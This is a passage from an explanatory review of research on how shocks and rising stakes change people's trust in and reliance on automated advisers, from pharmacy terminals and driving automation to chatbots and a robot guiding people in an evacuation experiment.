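# How sudden shifts in perceived risk change human reliance on automated systems

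## Trust, reliance and reliability, and how a shock can separate them

Automated systems now give advice or make decisions that once came only from people. Software screens job applicants, forecasts prices, checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations and answers questions in plain language. People can use such a system or go to a person instead, and if they use it, they can accept its output or check it. Psychologists and engineers have studied these choices for several decades under the name "trust in automation". More recently, economists and computer scientists have added experiments on advice from artificial intelligence (AI).

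A shock is a sudden event that changes perceived risk, such as an epidemic, a scandal, a crash or a disaster. Shocks can push people towards machines or away from them. An epidemic makes a crowded waiting room look dangerous, a bribery case makes officials look corrupt, and a self-driving car crash makes driving software look worse. It is fairly easy to find out whether people use machines more after a shock, but harder to tell whether they use them too much, because the shock may have changed the machine's accuracy, the human alternative, or only what people believe about either.

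### Trust, reliance and perceived risk

A pharmacy might have a terminal beside the counter where a customer can enter the medicines she takes and the one she wants to buy, and see whether the combination is safe. She can also queue and ask the pharmacist. The terminal's *reliability* is how often it gives the right output in the conditions in which customers use it. A terminal that did well in the maker's tests on common painkillers may do much worse for a customer with five prescriptions.

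*Trust* is an attitude, the customer's willingness to depend on the terminal when the outcome is uncertain. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that trust has a role only where there is uncertainty and something to lose. If the customer knew that the terminal never erred, or if its mistakes did her no harm, she would not need to trust it.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of using the system, following its advice or leaving it unchecked. It comes in degrees. The customer might read the screen and go home, or she might first ask the pharmacist about anything that surprised her. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes automation as something people switch on or off, but notes that this is a simplification.

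People who trust a system more tend to rely on it more, but the link is loose. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, report that its strength can vary widely. A customer who distrusts the terminal will still use it if the pharmacist has gone home, and one who trusts it may queue anyway because she likes the pharmacist. One of the models in their review, by Gao and Lee, makes the point formally. It treats a person's preference for automation over manual control as a difference:

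preference = trust in the automation − confidence in one's own control

The preference rises when trust rises, and it rises just as much when self-confidence falls. The same holds in the pharmacy if the pharmacist takes the place of the person's own skill. Customers can use the terminal more because they think less of the pharmacist, even if their opinion of the terminal hasn't changed. In the model, each new preference is a weighted average of the old preference and the latest beliefs about what machine and person can do, so a sudden change in beliefs would affect behaviour gradually, and the effect would also take time to wear off.

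*Perceived risk* is how likely and how bad a person thinks a harm is, which may differ from the real risk. Kohn and colleagues use a model of trust that separates perceived risk from both trust and the risky act. Their overview lists questionnaires and bodily signals as measures of trust, and observed behaviour as a measure of the act. It lists no measure of perceived risk, which it treats as part of the situation. That is reasonable when the situation is stable, but a shock changes perceived risk, and the overview lists no way to measure that change.

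A shock might also change trust itself, even if people learn nothing new about the machine. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish trust that comes from a person's character, trust learned from experience with the system, and situational trust, which depends on circumstances such as workload and mood. Situational trust can change even when the system's performance doesn't, so a frightened customer may come to trust the terminal more or less than before.

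Two more terms describe a general leaning for or against machines. *Algorithm aversion* is choosing a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Experiments have produced both, and *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments mostly from 2020 onwards, treats them as patterns that depend on context. Both are hard to infer from a person's choice. A customer who prefers the pharmacist is not averse to algorithms if the pharmacist makes fewer mistakes. She may also dislike handing over decisions. Irlenbusch cites work by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants underused both human and AI agents, even when those agents were demonstrably better than they were. Similarly, a customer who moves to the terminal because someone in the queue is coughing is not showing algorithm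 appreciation.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

*Over-reliance* means relying on a system when it is wrong or when a better option is available. A record of use alone cannot identify over-reliance because it doesn't show which outputs were wrong or how good the alternatives were. Irlenbusch similarly says that researchers cannot infer "calibrated reliance" from use, acceptance or delegation alone. This is the survey's central idea, and it means relying on AI when it improves decisions and holding back when its outputs are unreliable.

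*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or to change their answer.

Suppose that the terminal is right 75% of the time and that customers follow 60% of its advice. Behind the 60% lie two different rates. Customers follow 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, and 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60. Then an epidemic breaks out, and customers follow 75% of the advice. It would be natural to conclude that fear has made them credulous. But the new figure fits at least two patterns:

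| | Before the shock | After: 85% and 45% | After: 90% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice that customers follow | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Wrong advice that customers follow | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| All advice that customers follow | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Discernment (right minus wrong) | 40 points | 40 points | 60 points |
| Wrong advice followed, per 100 queries | 7.5 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| Correct final decisions, per 100 queries | 70 | 77.5 | 85 |

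Over-reliance is higher only in the pattern of 85% and 45%. In the pattern of 90% and 30%, customers follow as much wrong advice as before and more of the right advice, as one would hope if the epidemic had made them pay closer attention. The overall 75% rules out almost nothing, since it would also fit customers who follow all the right advice and none of the wrong, or all the wrong advice and two thirds of the right.

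*Discernment* is how much more often a person follows right advice than wrong advice. It is a useful summary of whether people can tell the two apart, but it doesn't capture the change here. Customers now follow right advice 85% of the time and wrong advice 45% of the time. The gap is still 40 points, as it was before the epidemic, because both rates rose by the same amount. A study therefore needs to report both rates, not only the gap.

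The bottom row of the table is a little awkward for anyone who thinks of over-reliance as harm. The screen can show only "safe" or "not safe", so a customer who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, and one who rejects right advice ends up with the wrong one. With 85% and 45%, over-reliance has grown and customers nevertheless decide better than before the epidemic. The terminal is right three times out of four, and they had been throwing away a lot of good advice. (If a false "safe" does far more damage than a false "not safe", the sum could come out differently.)

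Measured rates can look much worse than these invented ones. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. When participants consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a discernment of about 13 points. People without access to the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

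The 79.8% figure overstates deference, because some participants who appeared to follow the chatbot's wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are already tempted to choose, and participants without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the wrong advice's effect. It probably understates the effect on those who asked for advice, since it averages over all the puzzles that the chatbot was set to answer incorrectly, and participants did not open the chatbot on nearly half of them.

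Researchers deal with this overlap by asking for the person's own answer first, then showing the advice, then asking for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found that procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. It allows researchers to measure two more precise rates: how often people who began with a wrong answer switch to right advice, and how often people who began with a right answer keep it despite wrong advice. Neither rate counts people who began with the same wrong answer the AI gave and kept it, though older methods would have scored them as over-reliant. The procedure may not reflect everyday behaviour, because committing to an answer in advance may itself make people less ready to defer, and customers at a terminal seldom write down a guess before using it.

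Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a deeper objection to counting mistakes, which is that a count can treat a person's best available policy as over-reliance. A customer who would be right 60% of the time on her own, and who can't tell the terminal's good outputs from its bad ones, does best to always follow the terminal if it is right more often than she is. She will then follow all of its errors, and a count would put her over-reliance at 100%. Guo and colleagues propose to look only at the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which she goes with the AI. She over-relies if that share is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information.

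Their framework also splits what people lose into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

Here R is the best expected score possible with the information available, and B is the score people actually reach. Rm is the best score possible while siding with the AI as often as those people did. Δ is the difference between R and the score from always following the better of the two advisers, human or machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that always following the terminal gives 75 correct decisions in 100 and perfect use of all the information gives 85. Customers get 77, but could get 82 if they followed the terminal just as often and chose perfectly when to follow it. Their reliance loss is (85 − 82)/10, or 0.3, and their discrimination loss is (82 − 77)/10, or 0.5. The bigger problem in this pharmacy is that customers accept the wrong items of advice,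 and telling them to use the terminal more often or less often would not help much.

The distinction is useful for shocks because fear could plausibly make people follow all advice more readily. It could also make them worse at choosing which advice to follow, without changing how much they follow. Counting only how often frightened people accept wrong advice would not separate these two effects.

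### Person or machine: a comparison of expected costs

The customer's choice between the queue and the terminal comes before she has seen any advice, so she has to make it on averages. Engineers have long framed the matter this way. Sheridan and Parasuraman, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for choosing between a human and an automatic system to detect faults. It takes the rates of missed faults and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and how common faults are to begin with. A cruder version, with only one kind of error, is enough here:

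expected cost = probability of error × loss from an error + cost of human contact, if any

Let the pharmacist err 5% of the time and a terminal, better than the one above, 8% of the time. Let an error cost 100, in whatever unit the customer uses for harm to her health. Asking the pharmacist then costs 5 on average and using the terminal costs 8, so she should queue. An epidemic can bring her to the terminal in several ways:

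| Situation | True cost of pharmacist | True cost of terminal | What the customer believes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No epidemic | 5 | 8 | The truth | Pharmacist |
| Infection risk adds 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 8 | The truth | Terminal |
| Infection risk adds 1.5 | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 | 8 | That the risk adds 6 | Pharmacist |
| No added risk | 5 | 8 | That the terminal errs 3% of the time | Pharmacist |
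| Infection risk adds 6, terminal errs 14% of the time | 5 + 6 = 11 | 14 | That the terminal still errs 8% of the time | Pharmacist |

If standing in the queue really adds an expected loss of 6, the customer is right to switch to the terminal, even though it has not improved and she need not think it has. Her reliance has increased while her trust has stayed the same, so it would be wrong to read her increased use as a sign of greater trust or gullibility.

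If the true added risk is only 1.5, she should have stayed in the queue, which scores 6.5 against 8 for the terminal. Her switch is over-reliance in the sense that a better option was available, but she made it because she misjudged the danger of infection. She judges the terminal accurately, so a notice about its error rate would not change her behaviour, while accurate information about infection might send her back to the counter.

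She might instead come to believe that the terminal errs only 3% of the time, perhaps because everyone around her has started using it. Comparing 3% with 5%, she would then prefer the terminal even with no infection going around. This is over-trust, and in this case she needs the notice about the error rate.

The last row is easy to overlook because nothing about the customer changes. She has switched to the terminal for a good reason, but then the epidemic also makes it less accurate, for instance because many people begin to take a new medicine that is missing from its database. At an error rate of 14%, the terminal costs 14, compared with 11 for the pharmacist. If she keeps using it, she is over-relying on it, in a sense because her trust has not fallen with its accuracy.

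Written generally, the machine is the better choice when

cost of human contact > (machine's error rate − human's error rate) × loss from an error

With the original numbers the right-hand side is 3, so any real infection cost above 3 justifies using the terminal. Different shocks affect different parts of the inequality. Danger from other people raises the left-hand side. A scandal about incompetent or corrupt professionals raises the error rate that people attribute to human advisers, and perhaps the true rate too. Higher stakes multiply the difference in error rates, which favours the more accurate adviser. If an error cost 300 instead of 100, the threshold would be 9, and an infection cost of 6 would no longer justify avoiding the pharmacist. If the authorities close the counter, customers can't choose between the two, so their use of the terminal is almost no evidence of what they think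 of it.

An observer in the shop cannot tell these customers apart, because all of them are using the terminal. To distinguish them, the observer would also need to know the real infection risk, the risk each customer perceives, and the real and perceived error rates of both the terminal and the pharmacist. All of this information is rarely available outside a laboratory. Early in an epidemic nobody knows the real infection risk, so a customer who overestimates it in the first week may have made a reasonable mistake.

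The sum also leaves out people's values. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which performance feedback increased reliance on AI but rarely removed people's wish to keep control, and warns that people who refuse an AI system may have a principled objection that others mistake for irrational dislike. Such values can be counted as another disadvantage of using the machine. But adding enough disadvantages can make any choice look rational, so these values are worth including only if someone has measured them independently of the choice they are meant to explain.

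### Over-reliance without any shock

People also follow bad advice from machines without a shock. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested this in an experiment with real payoffs. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), an earlier outline, describes the game. One player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a partner, in which case it triples. The partner then either keeps everything or gives half back. Partners change every round. In one round, the first player receives one piece of advice based on the new partner's past decisions and is told whether it comes from an AI or a human expert. Other participants get no advice, which shows how people judge the same record on their own.

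Klingbeil and colleagues found that people over-relied on advice simply because they knew it came from an AI. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often at a cost to themselves and to third parties. They received the advice only once, so they had no experience to justify this confidence. The finding may depend on the set-up, since a simplified online version with ChatGPT as the AI adviser and another participant as the human adviser found no significant difference between the two sources. But Irlenbusch reports a similar result from Chevrier and colleagues, whose participants were more likely to follow deficient advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result.

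*Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) reports a stock-forecasting experiment on whether people adjust their reliance on an algorithm to its accuracy. In the experiment, 288 students at Osaka University saw a year of prices for an unnamed American share and forecast the price 30 days later. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and gave a final one, with a payment that shrank as the error grew. Some learned at the start that the algorithm's average error was 4.9%, others that it was 18.4%. Students who forecast on their own in a practice round were off by about 8%, so the 4.9% algorithm was clearly more accurate than they were and the 18.4% algorithm clearly less.

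Tse and colleagues measured reliance as the fraction of the distance that a student moved from her first forecast towards the algorithm's, so 0 means ignoring the algorithm and 1 means copying it. Among students who had no practice round and could adjust their forecasts freely, average reliance was 0.515 for the good algorithm and 0.469 for the bad one, a difference that was not statistically significant. When students had to choose one forecast or the other, the gap was wider, at 0.624 against 0.476. Those given the bad algorithm still chose its forecast almost half the time, and their final forecasts were worse than their first ones.

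This is probably because the students knew the algorithm's error but not their own, and an error of 18.4% is hard to judge without having tried the task. In support of this explanation, students who could adjust freely moved only 0.171 of the way towards the bad algorithm after a practice round with feedback on their own forecasts. They would still have done better to ignore it. Practice also reduced reliance on the good algorithm when students had to choose between its forecasts and their own, although the feedback had just shown them that the algorithm was better than they were. So the students given the bad algorithm relied on it too much, while those given the good one showed something like algorithm aversion after practice. This is a reason to be wary of any claim that people in general trust machines too much.

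People may also follow a machine when the better course is to give no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature. The researchers picked questions that the language model they used nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. Across the conditions in which no money depended on the answer, access to the AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right.

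The experiment establishes that participants relied on wrong outputs, but it is weaker evidence that they ought to have known better. They did not know the advice was bad, and someone who has usually had good answers from a chatbot has some reason to expect another. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they infer from the bad advice that this was deference and could not be sensible delegation. The questions were also designed as traps, so the experiment does not show how often people meet such advice in daily life.

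The students in Osaka moved almost halfway towards a forecasting tool that was far less accurate than they were, although nothing in their instructions suggested panic. A researcher who finds investors doing the same during a market panic therefore cannot assume that the panic caused it. Only the difference between the frightened group and a comparable calm group can count as an effect of the shock, and the groups have to be compared separately for right and wrong advice. In a laboratory, researchers usually create these groups with a *salience manipulation*, a step that brings a threat to mind, for example by having a randomly chosen half of the participants read about an epidemic. Outside the laboratory, they need records from before the event or from a place that it did not reach.

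Shaw and Nave's participants followed four in five of the chatbot's wrong answers once they had consulted it. When reliance is already that high, a study may find no increase after a shock only because there was little room for one. The calm group in a study may also be less calm than it seems. Tse and colleagues, for example, ran their experiment online in the first week of December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

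## Raising the stakes of the task itself

Suppose a spreading infection weakens the kidneys, so that a combination of medicines that used to cause a rash can now put someone in hospital. A wrong answer from the pharmacy terminal does more harm than before, although neither the terminal nor the pharmacist makes more mistakes. If we compare expected harm, the higher stakes strengthen the case for relying on whichever of the two errs less, so they give no general reason to prefer people or machines.

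It does give a reason to check. Say that the pharmacist has gone home, and the customer can either accept the terminal's answer or look the medicines up in their leaflets. Looking them up is worthwhile when

share of errors that checking catches × probability of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

If the terminal errs 8% of the time, checking the leaflets catches three quarters of its errors, and each error means a loss of 100, then checking saves 6 on average. That isn't worthwhile for a customer who considers the effort of reading the leaflets equivalent to a loss of 10. If an error means a loss of 300, checking saves 18 and she should do it. She then relies on the terminal less, even though she trusts it as much as before. If she can't understand the leaflets, checking catches no errors, so it isn't worth the effort however large the loss.

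### Drivers in bad weather

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied checking in a driving simulator. Their 40 drivers, aged 19 to 52, had little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car kept its lane and speed by itself. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. Each drove the same 33 km of motorway three times, taking about 15 minutes each time.

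The first drive was in sunshine, and the system was highly reliable. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well it went. The car also drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. Drivers rated their trust eight times per drive on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average fell from 5.72 in the sunshine to 3.77 in the rain. They took manual control 3.32 times on average, up from 1.32, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video, down from 42%.

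The drifting complicates this comparison. Ebinger and colleagues included it as a sign that an accident had become more likely, and a small swerve within the lane does no harm in itself. But it also shows drivers that the car steers worse than it did in the first drive, which would be a reason to trust it less even on a dry road with no money at stake. The researchers collected trust ratings 10 and 90 seconds after the swerves, so drivers mostly gave them with a recent swerve in mind. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the nearly two-point drop came from the danger and how much from the steering. One drive with rain and steady steering, and another with sunshine and swerves, would have separated the two effects.

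Everyone also drove in the sunshine first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this worked against their result, since people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. That seems right for trust but less certain for the videos, which may have been less interesting the second time. They also conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. The direction of the response is sensible, since drivers can check the car by looking at the road. However, the study counted takeovers but didn't measure whether they made the drive any safer, so it can't distinguish good judgement from excessive caution.

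In the third drive, the researchers dropped the rain and the threat to drivers' pay, and made the car fail. Twice it swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the others. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected a late failure to reduce trust less, because drivers would understand the car better by then. Among drivers who had the early failures, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second one ended, and it recovered fully before the end of the drive. These drivers watched the road more while the car was failing, but soon went back to their videos.

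The full recovery may have been unwise. Someone who has seen a car leave its lane twice within a few kilometres might reasonably want more than ten faultless minutes before watching YouTube again. The car did work properly for the rest of the drive, but the drivers couldn't have known that it would, and the researchers had told them nothing about the system's limits. Ebinger and colleagues worry mainly about the benefits that drivers lose while they distrust a car that is working again.

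In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report to the US Air Force, Tyler Shaw (2022) describes an experiment that raised the stakes without changing the automation. Thirty participants received $50 each and defended a no-fly zone in a seven-minute simulated air battle. Each participant guarded one area with four drones, and an automated partner guarded another with four more. One group stood to lose $10 for missing a target score, and the other stood to lose $40. The $40 group intervened more often in the partner's area and let fewer enemies into the zone, but did not score significantly higher.

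Participants earned 30 points for shooting down a red enemy in the partner's area and 50 if the partner shot it down, but lost 30 if it got through. If the partner succeeds with probability q, leaving the enemy to the partner is worth 50q − 30(1 − q) points on average, which is more than the 30 for intervening when q is above 0.75. The other type of enemy, orange, has the same threshold. (This ignores the effort of intervening, any missed shots and the risk of neglecting one's own area.) The threshold is also the same whether $10 or $40 depends on the score, so the larger sum gave participants a reason to work harder but not to lower their opinion of the partner. Shaw suggests that people under-rely on automation when the stakes are high and make unnecessary work for themselves. That may be so, but fewer enemies got through, which suggests that some of the extra work was useful.

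Satterfield's dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, includes one experiment on low and high risk and another on prior experience. Satterfield found mixed evidence on whether trust falls as risk rises, and clearer evidence that people trust automation less if they have seen it fail in training.

### Choosing between an expert and a program

In many decisions, people have to choose an adviser beforehand and live with the result, unlike a driver, who can take back the wheel at any moment. In an experiment on such choices published in 2023, Filiz, Judek, Lorenz and Spiwoks compared three tasks in which failure does little harm (finding someone a date, choosing recipes for a meal box, forecasting the weather) with three in which it may do great harm (driving a passenger, reading an MRI scan, assessing a criminal case file). Algorithm aversion was more common in the serious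 tasks.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) concede in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* that the six tasks differ in many ways besides seriousness. Someone may prefer a lawyer to a program because legal files seem too complicated for software, regardless of the stakes. *Trust and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Nguyen, 2023), an undergraduate study of 120 people, has the same problem. Participants gave automated systems an average trust score of 3.35 in risky situations and 3.85 in safe ones, but the systems in the risky situations drove cars and flew planes, while those in the safe situations checked spelling and recommended films.

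The 2026 experiment keeps the task constant. It asked 150 students at a German university to imagine that they managed a large company facing a complicated decision. They could take the advice of a management consultant, who gets such decisions right in 60 cases out of 100, or of a computer program, which gets 70 right. For half of the students, failure would reduce the company's profit minimally. For the others, it would threaten the company's existence. This is how many chose the consultant:

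| | Slight consequences | Grave consequences |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |
| Business students | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) |
| Other students | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) |

The difference among all students is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056). Filiz and colleagues point out that it is much larger among business students (p = 0.008), who they suggest may be more familiar with such decisions. The last row, calculated by subtracting the business students from the total, shows a difference in the opposite direction. The groups are so small that this reversal may well be noise, but their size is also a reason to be cautious about the result for business students.

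If the effect is real, it is the opposite of what the expected-cost comparison supports. Choosing the consultant lowers the company's chance of success by ten percentage points, which matters most when its survival is at stake. Even so, 69% of students in the grave condition chose the program. It is unclear why the others chose the consultant. Students earned €1 for a successful decision in both conditions, so the grave consequences fell entirely on an imaginary firm. The instructions described the consultant as "experienced and highly respected" and the program only as specialised. Some students may have thought that a manager who ruins a company has a better excuse if a respected consultant advised the decision.

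In an older experiment, Lyons and Stokes (2011, *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*) had 40 people choose routes for a military convoy, with guidance from a human aid and information from an automated map. Participants followed the human less when the risk of attack was highest, which suggests that they relied more on the map. But they reported no corresponding difference in how much they intended to rely on each.

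*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) criticises that experiment because its sample was small and the human's recommendations may have been inconsistent. If the human's advice looked worse in the dangerous scenario, people could have abandoned it for that reason rather than because of the danger. In the paper's own version, 126 students made a single choice between a route that the map favoured and a different one that an intelligence officer recommended in a video. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but trusted the map no more or less.

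The two experiments measured different things, although Pearson and colleagues present their result as a direct contrast with the earlier one. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and recorded which route people took. Pearson and colleagues did not vary the danger, and asked students after their choice how risky the situation had seemed and how much they trusted each source. An officer who talks convincingly about a dangerous city could raise both answers, so perceived risk need not have caused the trust.

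### Advice with money at stake

In the experiments with consultants and convoys, people chose one option over another. When people instead answer on their own first and then revise after seeing advice, researchers can see whether higher stakes change how they respond to correct and incorrect advice.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked online workers to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict. Forty workers received fixed pay. Another 45 believed that each mistake would take 80 cents from a possible $2 bonus on half the reviews, and 10 cents from a possible $1 bonus on the other half. In the 80-cent set, workers who had first answered wrongly switched to correct advice more often than workers on fixed pay, and they resisted wrong advice about equally well. In the 10-cent set, they resisted wrong advice less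 well than workers on fixed pay. Haduong and Smith conclude that high stakes lead people to use AI advice more appropriately.

The improvement was tiny. On the study's measure of effect size, 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap, and the gain in following right advice was 0.023. A difference that small could hardly be significant among 85 people, so the test presumably counted each decision as a separate observation. That exaggerates the evidence, because one worker's decisions are not independent of each other. Final answers were right 48% of the time with fixed pay and 49% with performance pay, about the same as guessing. The AI had scored 86% in testing, but it was little help here because the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong on about half of them. When they repeated the experiment with 76 other workers and highlighted the words behind each of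 the AI's verdicts, the gain in following right advice was no longer significant.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), a separate study with the same main title, found that higher stakes made reliance worse. In the experiment, 52 people looked at pictures of creatures built from blocks and decided whether each had an invented bone disease, based on whether it showed at least two symptoms. They judged 40 pictures alone, then the same 40 with recommendations from an AI that was right on 28. One group read that the disease was mild and the possible bonus was £1.50. The other read that the disease was life-threatening and the possible bonus was £4.50.

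The high-stakes group spent longer on each picture, followed more of the wrong recommendations and was no more accurate. When the AI contradicted a correct initial answer, the median participant kept that answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes (p = 0.054). High-stakes participants may also have switched to correct advice slightly more often (67% against 61%), though that gap could easily be chance. They seem to have become more willing to follow the AI in general.

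Johnson adds that under high stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The reported figures suggest a weaker effect, in which thinking longer stopped helping but did no harm. With low stakes, each additional standard deviation of time was associated with about 3.09 times the odds of keeping a right answer. With high stakes, that factor is multiplied by 0.32, which brings it to almost exactly 1.

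Both groups gave the importance of the diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the difference in stakes may not have meant much to them. The groups also had different accuracy targets. The low-stakes group could keep part of its bonus with an accuracy as low as 60%, while the high-stakes group would lose its whole bonus at 75%. Always copying the AI gave 70%, enough for some of the smaller bonus and none of the larger one. A practice round in which the AI was right 14 times out of 20 should have given participants some idea of this. The high-stakes group therefore had less reason to copy the AI, but it followed more of the AI's mistakes.

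Marcoccia and colleagues, whose film questions were designed to make the AI answer wrongly, ran much larger tests. In three experiments with about 2,500 people in total, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the first, people with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those without, and answered 17% correctly rather than 10%. The second experiment reminded people of the money before every question and produced a similar change. In the third, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people with money at stake still answered 14% correctly, compared with 7% for the others, so they must have discounted some of the advice they saw.

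These gains are modest compared with the errors that remained. Participants in the first experiment got only 17% of answers right and lost more than 6 cents per question on average. They could decline at no cost, but did so only 2% of the time. Because the AI was almost always wrong, any move away from its advice tended to improve accuracy, so participants who rejected more of all advice, good or bad, would have looked just as prudent.

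### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from whether extra effort could help people do the task. Ebinger and colleagues recruited licensed drivers, who could look at the road and take the wheel. Diagnosing the block creatures was harder. Johnson suggests that participants could not easily check their own diagnoses, and that pressure then led them to defer to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility. Spotting fake reviews was harder still. People did no better than chance, and they also changed their minds after advice more often with performance pay (16.3% of decisions) than with fixed pay (11.6%). The two studies called *Raising the Stakes* are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. People who have more to lose and can't tell good advice from bad seem to give the machine's advice somewhat more weight.

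The film questions fit this account less well, because participants relied on the AI less when money was at stake even though they had no other way to look up a turtle's colour. They could decline to answer, but declining rose by only a few percentage points, so most of those who turned away from the AI must have answered for themselves, perhaps some of them from memory of the film.

Who bears the loss also matters. Participants who stood to lose their own money on film questions moved away from bad advice, while students deciding for an imaginary company moved, if anything, away from the better adviser. People responsible for others can also want to be able to justify their choice afterwards, a motive that the expected-cost comparison leaves out. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made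 the use of AI advice less appropriate. No experiment described here ran the obvious test of giving the same people the same choice once for themselves and once for someone else.

It is also unclear how real the stakes were. The convoy and the company were hypothetical, and people who imagine a disaster may report what they think a responsible person would do. The money was more tangible, but the sums were small, and the driving, hotel-review and block-creature studies paid everyone in full at the end. No participants believed they were in physical danger, whereas people who follow a robot during a fire alarm may.

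Higher stakes may also change how closely people's behaviour follows their trust in a system. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 people a simulated flight task and a warning system that was 90% or 60% reliable. The system's errors affected how people responded to it. In separate analyses of the high-risk and low-risk groups, particular components of trust helped to explain those responses only in the high-risk group. If this holds more widely, higher stakes might lead people who already trust a machine to rely on it more and those who distrust it to stop using it. The average change in a study would then depend on how many of each it recruited.

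## Emergencies: what fear does to the judgement of advice

When a building fills with smoke, choosing the wrong exit can kill, so far more is at stake than a bonus. The people inside may also be afraid, and fear could change how well they judge advice. The proposed process has four steps. Someone notices a threat and becomes afraid. Her fear lowers her confidence in her own judgement or leaves her less attention for checking advice. She then follows advice more readily than usual, and finally follows it regardless of its quality.

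A frightened person who follows more advice is not necessarily over-relying on it, because the additional advice she follows might all be good. People could also follow advice more readily in an emergency without being afraid. In a fire, checking directions means staying longer near the smoke, so a calm person might accept directions that she would question on an ordinary day.

A threat does not always frighten people. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, notes that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. Many people who hear an alarm assume it is false and do nothing. Experimenters therefore can't assume that an alarm will frighten participants.

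### The robot in the smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just guided them badly. Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the procedure. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. The robot went straight there with some volunteers, but with others it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Each volunteer then closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

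When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights and white arms for pointing. It pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although half had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier.

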